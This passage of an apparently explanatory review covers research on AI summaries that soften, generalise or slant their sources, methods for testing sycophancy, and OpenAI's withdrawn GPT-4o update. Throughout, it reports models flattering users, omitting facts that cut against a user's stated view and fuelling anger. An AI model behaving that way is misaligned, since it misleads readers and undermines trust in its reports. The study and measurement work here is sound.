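| The mayor lied to parents for three years about lead in a school's water. | Accusation presented as fact |

The first summary drops the disgust but keeps everything a reader would need to reply. The second and third lose information, although the column supports every word of them.

The first three would probably all get a low rating for anger, so the 56.1% figure can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. The figure for slant has a similar problem, because Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that the writer of a text merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. "The columnist accuses the mayor" describes somebody else's view, so the model could rate that summary as neutral even though it reports the whole attack. Some of the measured reduction in slant may therefore only reflect proper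 attribution. Xia and colleagues did not count how many of the more neutral summaries still stated the article's position.

One of their examples falls between the two. In Comet's summary, an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading. In Edge's, the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and argues that a critic oversimplifies the facts. Edge's summary keeps the argument about the critic but turns the main claim into an open question.

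To check a summary of an opinion piece, a reader can first note from the source who makes the main accusation, against whom, what it is, and what the author wants done about it. The summary should include all four unless there is a good reason to leave one out. Verbs such as "discusses", "explores" and "raises concerns about" are a quick clue to softening, since they often replace a position the author took.

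The names need checking too. People checked 880 summary sentences by hand and found 163 that the articles contradicted or did not confirm. Of these, 51 were attribution errors, which often arose when a summary merged what two people had said.

Sometimes the reader of a summary needs to know how strongly the writer of the source felt. A manager who sorts complaints by urgency, for example, needs to know which customers are furious and which are mildly annoyed. A short quotation from the complaint is more useful for this than a calm paraphrase.

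### Product reviews and interviews

Models can soften praise as well as criticism. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open-weight models on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average. In the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), which covers more models, the average is 26.42%.

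The earlier version also gives the direction of each change. Adding up its figures produces these ranges across the four models, as shares of all summaries:

| Source texts | Towards neutral | Away from neutral | From positive to negative or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 9.5% to 28.1% | 2.4% to 3.1% | 1.6% to 4.0% |
| Interviews | 11.2% to 15.5% | 9.7% to 11.5% | 0.1% to 0.8% |

For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries by three of the models and 21.2% of those by the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. For interviews, the evidence of softening is weak. Llama 3 8B, for example, changed 8.9% of them from negative to neutral but 8.0% from neutral to negative.

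According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers also tested whether reframed summaries affect buyers. They chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

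That is a large effect, but it comes from hand-picked cases and mostly shows what happens when a summary hides complaints. In one case, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the summary of a headlamp review kept the praise but left out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the reviewer had taken off. The more common shift, from positive to neutral, would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment did not measure that separately, so we can't use the 84% to estimate how an average summary affects sales.

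Even for a short review, human and model judgements of whether a summary is softer than the original can differ. One reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and appearance but was returning it, mainly because it had too little storage. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, while ScienceBlog describes the same summary as a list of minor drawbacks set against the tablet's strengths. The details are easier to agree on. The summary kept some of the praise, the storage problem, the battery drain and the return, but left out that the reviewer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time.

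A website's summary of many reviews may be more positive than the reviews themselves. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where guests most need a warning.

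Some of that gap may come from the scoring method. A program called VADER scored the texts by their wording, and a single text with plenty of favourable words can score close to 1. The figure for the reviews is an average across delighted and furious guests, so a fair summary of mostly positive reviews could still score higher. A better test would count how many of the most frequent complaints about each hotel appear in its summary.

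### Essays written with a model's help

Essays can also drift towards neutral positions when people write them with a model, though this is a different task from summarising. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and about half of those used it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people with no access.

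This is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that 68.9% of the essays were neutral. Participants were randomly assigned, but they chose how much to use the model, which weakens the comparison. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Participants who used it only a little, mostly for information or advice, wrote essays much closer to the control group's.

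A second experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The models' general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive language than the drafts and 24% to 38% more negative language, while the students' own revisions changed the amount of either only a little. One draft ended by saying that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. The first change made the sentence firmer and the second made it more favourable to the technology, so "neutral" would be a poor description of the result.

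### Summaries that are sharper than the source

Some summaries are more pointed than their source. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for framing, which they define as presenting an article through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by using loaded words or assigning blame. They collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from small early models to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama. They used votes from three GPT models to decide whether each summary was framed.

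An expert also labelled 320 of the summaries. Of those that the models had called framed, the expert agreed on 77.8%, and of those they had called unframed, the expert considered 16.3% framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the results. If the models call a share $p$ of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate is

$$\text{Framing rate} = 0.778\,p + 0.163\,(1-p)$$

The rate for human summaries was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both. The smaller models often had lower rates than the human summaries, but partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. The correction assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes on every system, so small differences between systems mean little.

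A summary can become more dramatic while losing specific detail. In one pair of summaries, the human version reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. In the system's version, the country has been hit by "a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals". That version doesn't name the animals or the products, or mention the study.

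These results are compatible with the browser audit. Xia and colleagues compared model summaries with their sources, many of which were partisan, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared model summaries with human summaries of BBC news. A model could tone down a furious column and still add a loaded word to a plain report. Framing also includes selective omission, so a summary that played down a scandal could count as framed. The systems tested are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

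Summaries of life stories show both faults in the same models. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open-weight models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. One Black interviewee talked about growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". Another man described doing well at school before becoming addicted, partly because of his family, but the summary presented his whole life as revolving around addiction.

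Three psychology students who read eight of the interviews in full often noticed that the models had left out painful events or passed over them quickly. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and summaries of another omitted a woman's detailed account of being molested as a child. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the second omission, but they did not test this.

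Another summary mentioned the murder of an interviewee's father in a matter-of-fact way. That would be acceptable for many purposes, since the reader still learns what happened. It would be less so for psychologists who study how people talk about their lives, because the way the interviewee told the story is part of their evidence. The "hatred" summary would mislead both kinds of reader. A checker therefore has to look for feelings and accusations that the summary has added, as well as those it has lost.

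## Checking whether the summary has been slanted towards the person asking

The browser audit by Xia and colleagues found softened summaries even when users had given no opinion, so a bland summary is weak evidence of sycophancy. To test for sycophancy, a checker has to keep the source text fixed, change only what users reveal about their views, and see whether the summary changes.

### The paired test

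Suppose a company's report on its trial of a four-day week records a fall in sick leave and some missed deadlines. A checker pastes the report into a new conversation and adds, "I'm in favour of the four-day week. Please summarise this." In a second conversation the checker claims to be against it, and in a third gives no opinion. If the summaries for the supporter regularly leave out the missed deadlines and the summaries for the opponent regularly leave out the fall in sick leave, the model is slanting its summaries towards the user.

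Testing a model on only one side of a question can mislead. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), users took each side of a question in 20 trials. On cats against dogs, the model agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. On remote work, it agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in only 10%, so it mostly kept to one position. A checker who tested only the first side in each case would have seen 100% agreement on both questions.

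Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the paired test into a number. They add a nudge to a question, such as "I'm certain it's the case", then the opposite nudge, and compare how often the model gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{nudged towards yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{nudged towards no})+\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time with the first nudge and 40% with the second scores 0.30. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved away from the user's view.

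Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral conflicts, choices between two answers, and debate questions. On the moral conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or roughly 1.3 and 3.3 times as many answers in the direction of the nudge. More confident nudges generally had more effect, except that Claude Haiku 4.5's answers moved slightly against the user on debate questions.

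Very high scores on this measure need careful interpretation. Mistral's highest was 5.97, which taken literally means it gave the answer almost a million times as often under one nudge as under the other. With 500 prompts per collection, the smallest share above zero is 0.2%, so no score can exceed about 2.7 unless the model never gave the answer under one of the nudges. Above that, the score depends mostly on $\tau$, so the two percentages are more informative.

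The models in this test gave one-word answers. A summary can slant more subtly, by keeping one side's facts and dropping the other's, so it has to be scored differently.

### Scoring a slanted summary

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, label each fact in the source as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, then check which facts the summary includes. If the source has $F$ favourable facts and $U$ unfavourable ones, and the summary keeps $f$ and $u$ of them, then

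$$\text{Favourability score} = \frac{f}{F} - \frac{u}{U}$$

Suppose the report on the four-day week contains ten facts that favour the policy and ten that count against it. The three requests might produce these (invented) results:

| Person asking | Favourable facts kept | Unfavourable facts kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 8 | 4 | +0.4 |
| No stated view | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Opponent | 5 | 7 | −0.2 |

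Each of the three summaries keeps 12 of the 20 facts, so coverage is 60%, and faithfulness could be 100%. Neither score would reveal the slant. The gap between the supporter's summary and the opponent's is 0.6, and two-thirds of it comes from the model's shift towards the supporter.

The right baseline is the score for the neutral request, which won't always be 0. If the strongest evidence in the report supports the four-day week, a good summary may well keep more of the favourable facts. A score of +0.4 for a supporter's summary would be weak evidence of slanting if the neutral summaries scored +0.35.

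### Summaries for different sides of a court case

Cho and colleagues applied their score to 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each summarised every decision four times, making 1,600 summaries. For criminal cases, the prompts assigned the role of judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer, or no role. For private cases, the two lawyers instead represented the plaintiff and the respondent (the party being sued). The researchers also scored summaries by experts from a Swiss law blog.

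GPT-4o listed the facts and the steps of legal reasoning in each decision. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then separately judged which of these were favourable and which each summary had kept. The table gives both judges' average scores for the criminal cases, with GPT-4o's first. A positive score means the summary was slanted towards the defendant.

| Summary written for | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
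| Defence lawyer | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.025 / −0.036 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 / 0.019 | −0.093 / −0.105 |
| Judge | 0.026 / 0.030 | −0.071 / −0.097 |
| No role | 0.047 / 0.048 | −0.044 / −0.061 |
| Law blog (human experts) | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.037 / −0.062 |

For facts in criminal law, defence summaries scored only 0.011 to 0.022 higher than prosecution summaries, although the paper describes the pattern as strong and consistent. If a decision had 50 facts on each side, a gap of 0.02 would amount to a single fact. The scores varied by more than that between versions of the scoring. Defence summaries also favoured the defendant less than summaries with no role did, and they scored the same as the experts' blog.

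The gap in legal reasoning is larger, at about 0.07 with either judge, and is in the expected direction. Even the defence summaries kept slightly more of the reasoning that went against the defendant. This may be because the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, and a summary has to explain the outcome. In private law, summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer scored 0.016 to 0.025 higher on facts than those for the respondent's lawyer. On reasoning, the two judges disagreed about which lawyer's summaries favoured the plaintiff more.

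Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. Five criminal cases is a small sample, and the readers agreed only moderately with one another, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

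Emphasis probably explains why people saw much more slant than the fact counts showed. On average, o1's defence summaries ran to 670 words, against 337 for summaries with no role, yet defence summaries included fewer of the facts. Much of the extra length was presumably argument. The favourability score covers only what a summary includes, so a checker should also look at which facts come first and which ones the summary explains away.

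### Following instructions

One objection to calling any of this sycophancy is that the user asked for a one-sided summary. The defence prompt included instructions to summarise the arguments that support the client, give the facts behind them, and refute likely counterarguments. A lawyer preparing a defence could reasonably complain if the summary were not one-sided.

Cho and colleagues report that summaries tended to favour the assigned role "even when prompts include balancing instructions". The judge's prompt required an impartial decision, and the prosecutor's required attention to evidence both for and against guilt, as Swiss law does. The defence prompt had no such instruction, so the study can't show whether asking for balance would have corrected a defence summary.

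The prompts that asked for balance gave mixed results. Prosecution summaries were the most even-handed of all on facts, scoring 0.001 and 0.019, but leaned furthest against the defendant on reasoning. This fits the claim that balancing instructions don't remove selection. However, the supposedly impartial judge's summaries leaned almost as far, so the prosecutor's role can't explain much of the lean.

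Telling a model directly to resist the user's view is also unreliable. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models "Do not be sycophantic", the effect of the nudge shrank in some models and grew in others. Their test used debate questions, so it doesn't show what would happen with a court decision.

In a fairer test of sycophancy, the user would mention being a defence lawyer and then ask for an ordinary summary. Cho and colleagues worry that models will learn to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant summaries without being asked, but they did not test this.

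### When users only mention their views

Most of the evidence on how models respond when users reveal a view without asking for a slant comes from answers rather than summaries. None of the studies below gave a model a fixed document, a plain request for a summary and a user's opinion together. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it required every answer to come from a fixed set of medical trial abstracts.

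Yun and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of opposite questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" The models had to cite the abstracts and aim for 150 words per answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as reporting a higher, lower, similar or uncertain outcome with the treatment. The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

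Even with identical wording, 23.8% of pairs of answers disagreed. Changing the question from positive to negative added about four percentage points. This effect rose to nearly eight points in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. The estimate assumes that negative questions produce answers as consistent as positive ones, since the researchers repeated only the positive question.

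General similarity measures would not have detected the change in conclusions. Pairs of answers to opposite questions were almost as close in overall meaning as pairs of answers to the same question, and the trials they cited overlapped about as much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) also found that wording affected how models answered health questions with supplied documents. Models were most accurate when the question assumed the right answer, less accurate when it was neutral, and least accurate when it assumed the wrong one.

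*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a user's views can change which facts a model includes. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models for commentary of up to 200 words on each item. Some prompts added an opinion from the user, some added a profile of the user's political group, and some added both. The opinions used only evidence already in the news item, so they gave the model no new facts.

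A panel of three model judges flagged responses that left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's:

| Information about the user | Responses that omitted one side |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Political profile | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

The same kind of omission could easily occur in a summary, but the effect may not be the same size. Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion on the news, which invites a model to take a side. In the combined condition, they also told the models that the analysis was for a user with the given background, which some models may have treated as a request to tailor it.

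Models that reacted strongly to user profiles often reacted weakly to stated opinions. Fu and colleagues scored models' responses on a scale from −10 to +10 and measured the distance between those given to left-wing and right-wing users. For Llama 3.3 70B the distance was 4.6 points with profiles and 10.3 with opinions. For Kimi K2.5 it was 15.8 with profiles, but with opinions the model moved 5.2 points in the opposite direction to the user. Testing Kimi only with stated opinions would have missed its strong reaction to profiles.

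"Identity" here means political identity. The profiles described groups such as "Committed Conservatives", which strongly hinted at the user's views. Other personal details seem to matter much less. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, added biographies to survey questions and found that race, gender, age and education had only small effects, while stated ideology had a large one. On a five-point scale, the answers given to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, the largest gap. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports a similar shift in all 21 models that Brazilian researchers tested.

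Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that loaded words could act as a cue. They asked the same policy questions on several topics using pairs of terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. A request to summarise "this report on illegal immigrants" may therefore not be neutral, even if the user states no opinion.

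### Conversation histories and stored profiles

Chatbots can also pick up a user's views from earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then each explained a possible government policy on a topic such as immigration or taxes, with and without the student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, on a scale from 1 to 4.

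Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the student's views. Each model guessed the student's politics, and the student rated the guess. When the student rated it "very accurate", the explanations were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model inferred nothing. Some of this difference may reflect generous raters, because the same student judged both the guess and the explanations.

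*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in longer political conversations with simulated users who never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user, which would be a serious fault in a summary of evidence.

Profiles built from the students' data had larger effects on requests for personal advice. Jain and colleagues condensed each student's history into a profile, as the memory features in commercial chatbots do, and asked about conflicts in which the user had behaved badly. With the profile, the share of responses that did not even hint that the user was at fault rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The profiles came with an instruction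 to personalise the answer, which may account for part of the rise.

A profile may also increase sycophancy by leaving out the assistant's side of the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found less sycophancy when the stored record included that side than with any of the off-the-shelf memory systems it tested, and recall of facts was as good.

Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. So if adding a long personal history changes a summary, the cause may be the extra text rather than what it reveals about the person. In a paired test, the neutral request should therefore include unrelated text of similar length. Anyone running the test on a personal account should also switch off its memory, or all three requests may include the same information about the user.

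### When the text is about the user

The personal-advice test follows a method from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which defines *social sycophancy* as excessive protection of a user's "face", the image that people want to have of themselves. A model can protect face by offering reassurance, avoiding clear guidance or accepting a doubtful assumption, even if the user has stated no belief that could be right or wrong.

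Vagueness can count as sycophancy under this definition. When asked for general advice, 11 models avoided direct guidance 84% of the time, compared with 21% for people. But that comparison doesn't show whether a model would be equally vague with the other party to a dispute.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also took 1,591 Reddit disputes in which readers had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. The figure was 15% each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

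This test is looser than one with a fixed source, because each party tells the story differently. An account rewritten from the other person's side may leave out or excuse whatever made them look bad, and a human adviser who heard only that account might also sympathise with them.

The benchmark tests advice, but the same pressure could affect summaries of appraisals, peer reviews or complaints about the user. To check for this, a user can request a summary of the same performance review twice, once as the employee and once as the manager who has to act on it. The employee's summary may reasonably be kinder in tone, but it should still include the missed targets.

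### How many repeats

To see how large a gap random variation alone can produce, suppose a model keeps each of the 20 facts in the four-day-week report with a probability of 60%, whoever is asking. If the facts are independent and the checker collects $n$ summaries per side, the standard error of the gap between the two average scores is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{0.6\times0.4}{10}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{10}\right)} \approx \frac{0.31}{\sqrt{n}}$$

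About 95% of gaps due to chance fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which gives these limits:

| Summaries per side | Largest gap that chance could easily produce |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.14 |

So the gap of 0.6 in the example could just about be chance if it came from one supporter's summary and one opponent's. An average gap of 0.6 over five summaries per side would be convincing evidence of slant. Ten per side is a sensible minimum for everyday checks, though even then a gap below 0.2 would be weak evidence.

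These limits are only a guide, because models tend to keep the most prominent facts every time, which reduces the variation between summaries, but may also drop related facts together, which increases it. A checker can measure the variation by collecting 20 neutral summaries, splitting them at random into two groups of ten and comparing the groups' average scores. Repeating the split many times shows how large a gap arises when nobody has stated a view.

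Researchers differ in how many repeats they use. Cho and colleagues generated three summaries per role in a preliminary test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each loaded question five times, and *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* used 20 trials. Subbiah and colleagues also collected a set of summaries for each life story.

Summarising the same document more times is a poor way to find small effects. To detect a gap of 0.02, like the one for facts in the Swiss criminal cases, a checker would need more than 900 summaries of a 20-fact report for each side. Spreading the summaries over many documents is more useful, because a model may slant its summary of a report on the four-day week but not its summary of one on bus timetables.

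## Why models generalise, soften and agree

A paired test can show that a model slants its summaries towards the user, but not why. Researchers have proposed five main causes of this slant and of generalising and softening: preference training, a tendency towards common phrasing, habits copied from human writers, the model's own beliefs, and summaries that are barely longer for longer sources. Several could act at once. Most of the evidence comes from chat answers and stories, so applying it to summaries takes some guesswork.

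### Preference training

Preference training usually works through a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. The training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. If two answers have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the standard formula for the probability that a rater picks the first is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

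If confident wording added 0.5 to an answer's score, a confident answer would beat an equally good hedged one 62% of the time. This preference is mild, but training applies it to a very large number of answers, so confident wording can become habitual.

Raters who haven't read the source closely can tell whether a summary is fluent, but not what it leaves out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that vague claims may also escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee add that raters may mark down hedged answers and precise but complex ones, which would teach models to make broad, confident statements.

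Peters and Chin-Yee reason that, if that is right, models still in development should over-generalise less than finished ones. They point to ChatGPT-4.5, then a "research preview", which broadened fewer medical abstracts than ChatGPT-4o did. This is weak support, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product and broadened even fewer, and the word "preview" doesn't show how much preference training a model has had.

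The evidence on hedges is better. In 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (not the team behind OmniCSEval) compared models at different stages of training on question answering. According to Belem and colleagues' summary of the results, models came to prefer phrases that strengthen certainty only after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models and human preference data also penalised expressions of uncertainty. But the models were answering questions, not summarising a source whose hedges they should keep, so the study doesn't show that preference training makes summaries drop hedges.

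Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of vagueness directly by having GPT-4o rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. In their example, the vague answer is that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health", while the specific answer mentions visceral fat, inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Four reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the vagueness pairs.

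Here the reward models favoured vague answers more than the people they stood in for, which changes the usual explanation that models learn vagueness from people who reward it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the vague answer lost, the models' disagreement with people on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. The preference therefore depends on the training data and can be reduced. The researchers tested only the reward models, so they didn't measure how much vaguer a language model would become by training on those scores.

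### The GPT-4o update

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was common in the five AI assistants they tested, and human preference data became one of the main suspected causes. The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew the update. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

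The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The users' approval should not have reassured OpenAI much, since people may approve of a model because it agrees with them.

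The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had confirmed that an early suspected cause, the line "try to match the user's vibe" in the model's instructions, did not cause the problem. It would have been easy to blame that line, because the behaviour improved after OpenAI changed the instructions.

The episode is good evidence that one training update can make a model much more agreeable. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things together and called its explanation an early assessment. The episode also makes it harder to explain softening as a result of training models to please users. This model fuelled users' anger, and a model trained to please an angry user might well keep the anger in a summary. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied toned anger down.

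### Tracing agreement to its source

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared three possible sources of sycophancy. They count only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said. Their categories include leaving out relevant concerns and creating a false balance, and a summary could do either without containing a false statement.

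They first examined human choices in three collections of preference data. For each pair of answers, a model judge scored how far each one agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
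| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in most pairs from two of the collections the answers were equally agreeable. People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is reasonable. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters strongly preferred agreement even with invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

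So the explanation that people reward flattery is too simple. Even when people choose sensibly, a model may learn to agree in general if agreement usually earns a reward when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

In their second experiment, which did involve training, Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, on scores from a judge that followed one set of instructions. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. The gap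 had been only 0.3 points after ten steps.

Three points is a modest effect, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they tested another 20 values picked at random, they found gaps in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant grading rule can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice. A rule against contention might also teach a model to soften a columnist's attack, but nobody has tested that.

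The third source is the context a model is given when someone uses it. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. Agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini), while a profile of somebody else made little difference. An unrelated technical conversation slightly lowered agreement, whereas Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations raised it in two models. Slant can therefore depend as much on the information a model is given about the user as on its training, and changing the memory settings may improve a summary more than changing the model.

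### Common phrasing

A second explanation doesn't depend on raters. A language model picks words by their probability, and general phrases are common because they fit many situations. A specific detail fits only a few, and its probability is often split among several wordings.

Here is an illustration with invented probabilities. A model is about to describe the fault in pump B from the maintenance report, and it has five possible phrases:

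| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| "three trips at 74 °C" | 15% |
| "trips on 3, 9 and 17 March" | 15% |
| "trips within 20 minutes of a restart" | 15% |
| "three trips in two weeks" | 15% |
| "recurring overheating issues" | 40% |

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the general phrase because it is the most likely single phrase. At a temperature of 1, it picks one of the four specific phrases 60% of the time. The temperature formula gives the general phrase a 64% chance at 0.5 and a 29% chance at 2. The general phrase is the most likely choice at low temperatures only because the specific phrases split their 60% between them.

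Real models choose pieces of words rather than whole phrases, and they are much more likely to use the source's wording when the source is in the prompt. The illustration also implies that a lower temperature should always make summaries more general, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it helps or harms.

Volunteer editors give a similar explanation in Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page for spotting chatbot text. They describe a regression to the mean, in which models replace rare facts with common, positive descriptions. In their example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". An earlier version of the page, quoted in Lit Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*, says that models "sand down specific, unusual, nuanced facts".

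In the train-coupling example, the new phrase is both vaguer and more exaggerated, so the explanation could cover over-generalisation as well as vague wording. The editors also noticed that chatbots present the view of one or two sources as that of a wider group. For example, in a copy of the page that Hicks (2025) posted as *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, a draft article says a musician's works "have been described as" exploring certain themes, but the source is the musician's own website.

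The page is a record of editors' observations, not an experiment. Much of the text they see may also come from chatbots that had no source, and so had little specific detail to use instead of common phrases. Hicke and colleagues' count of names in plot summaries fits this, since most of the gap between models and Wikipedia closed once the models had the full novel. Models probably fall back on common phrasing less when they summarise a source than when they write from memory.

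### Why a generic seems acceptable

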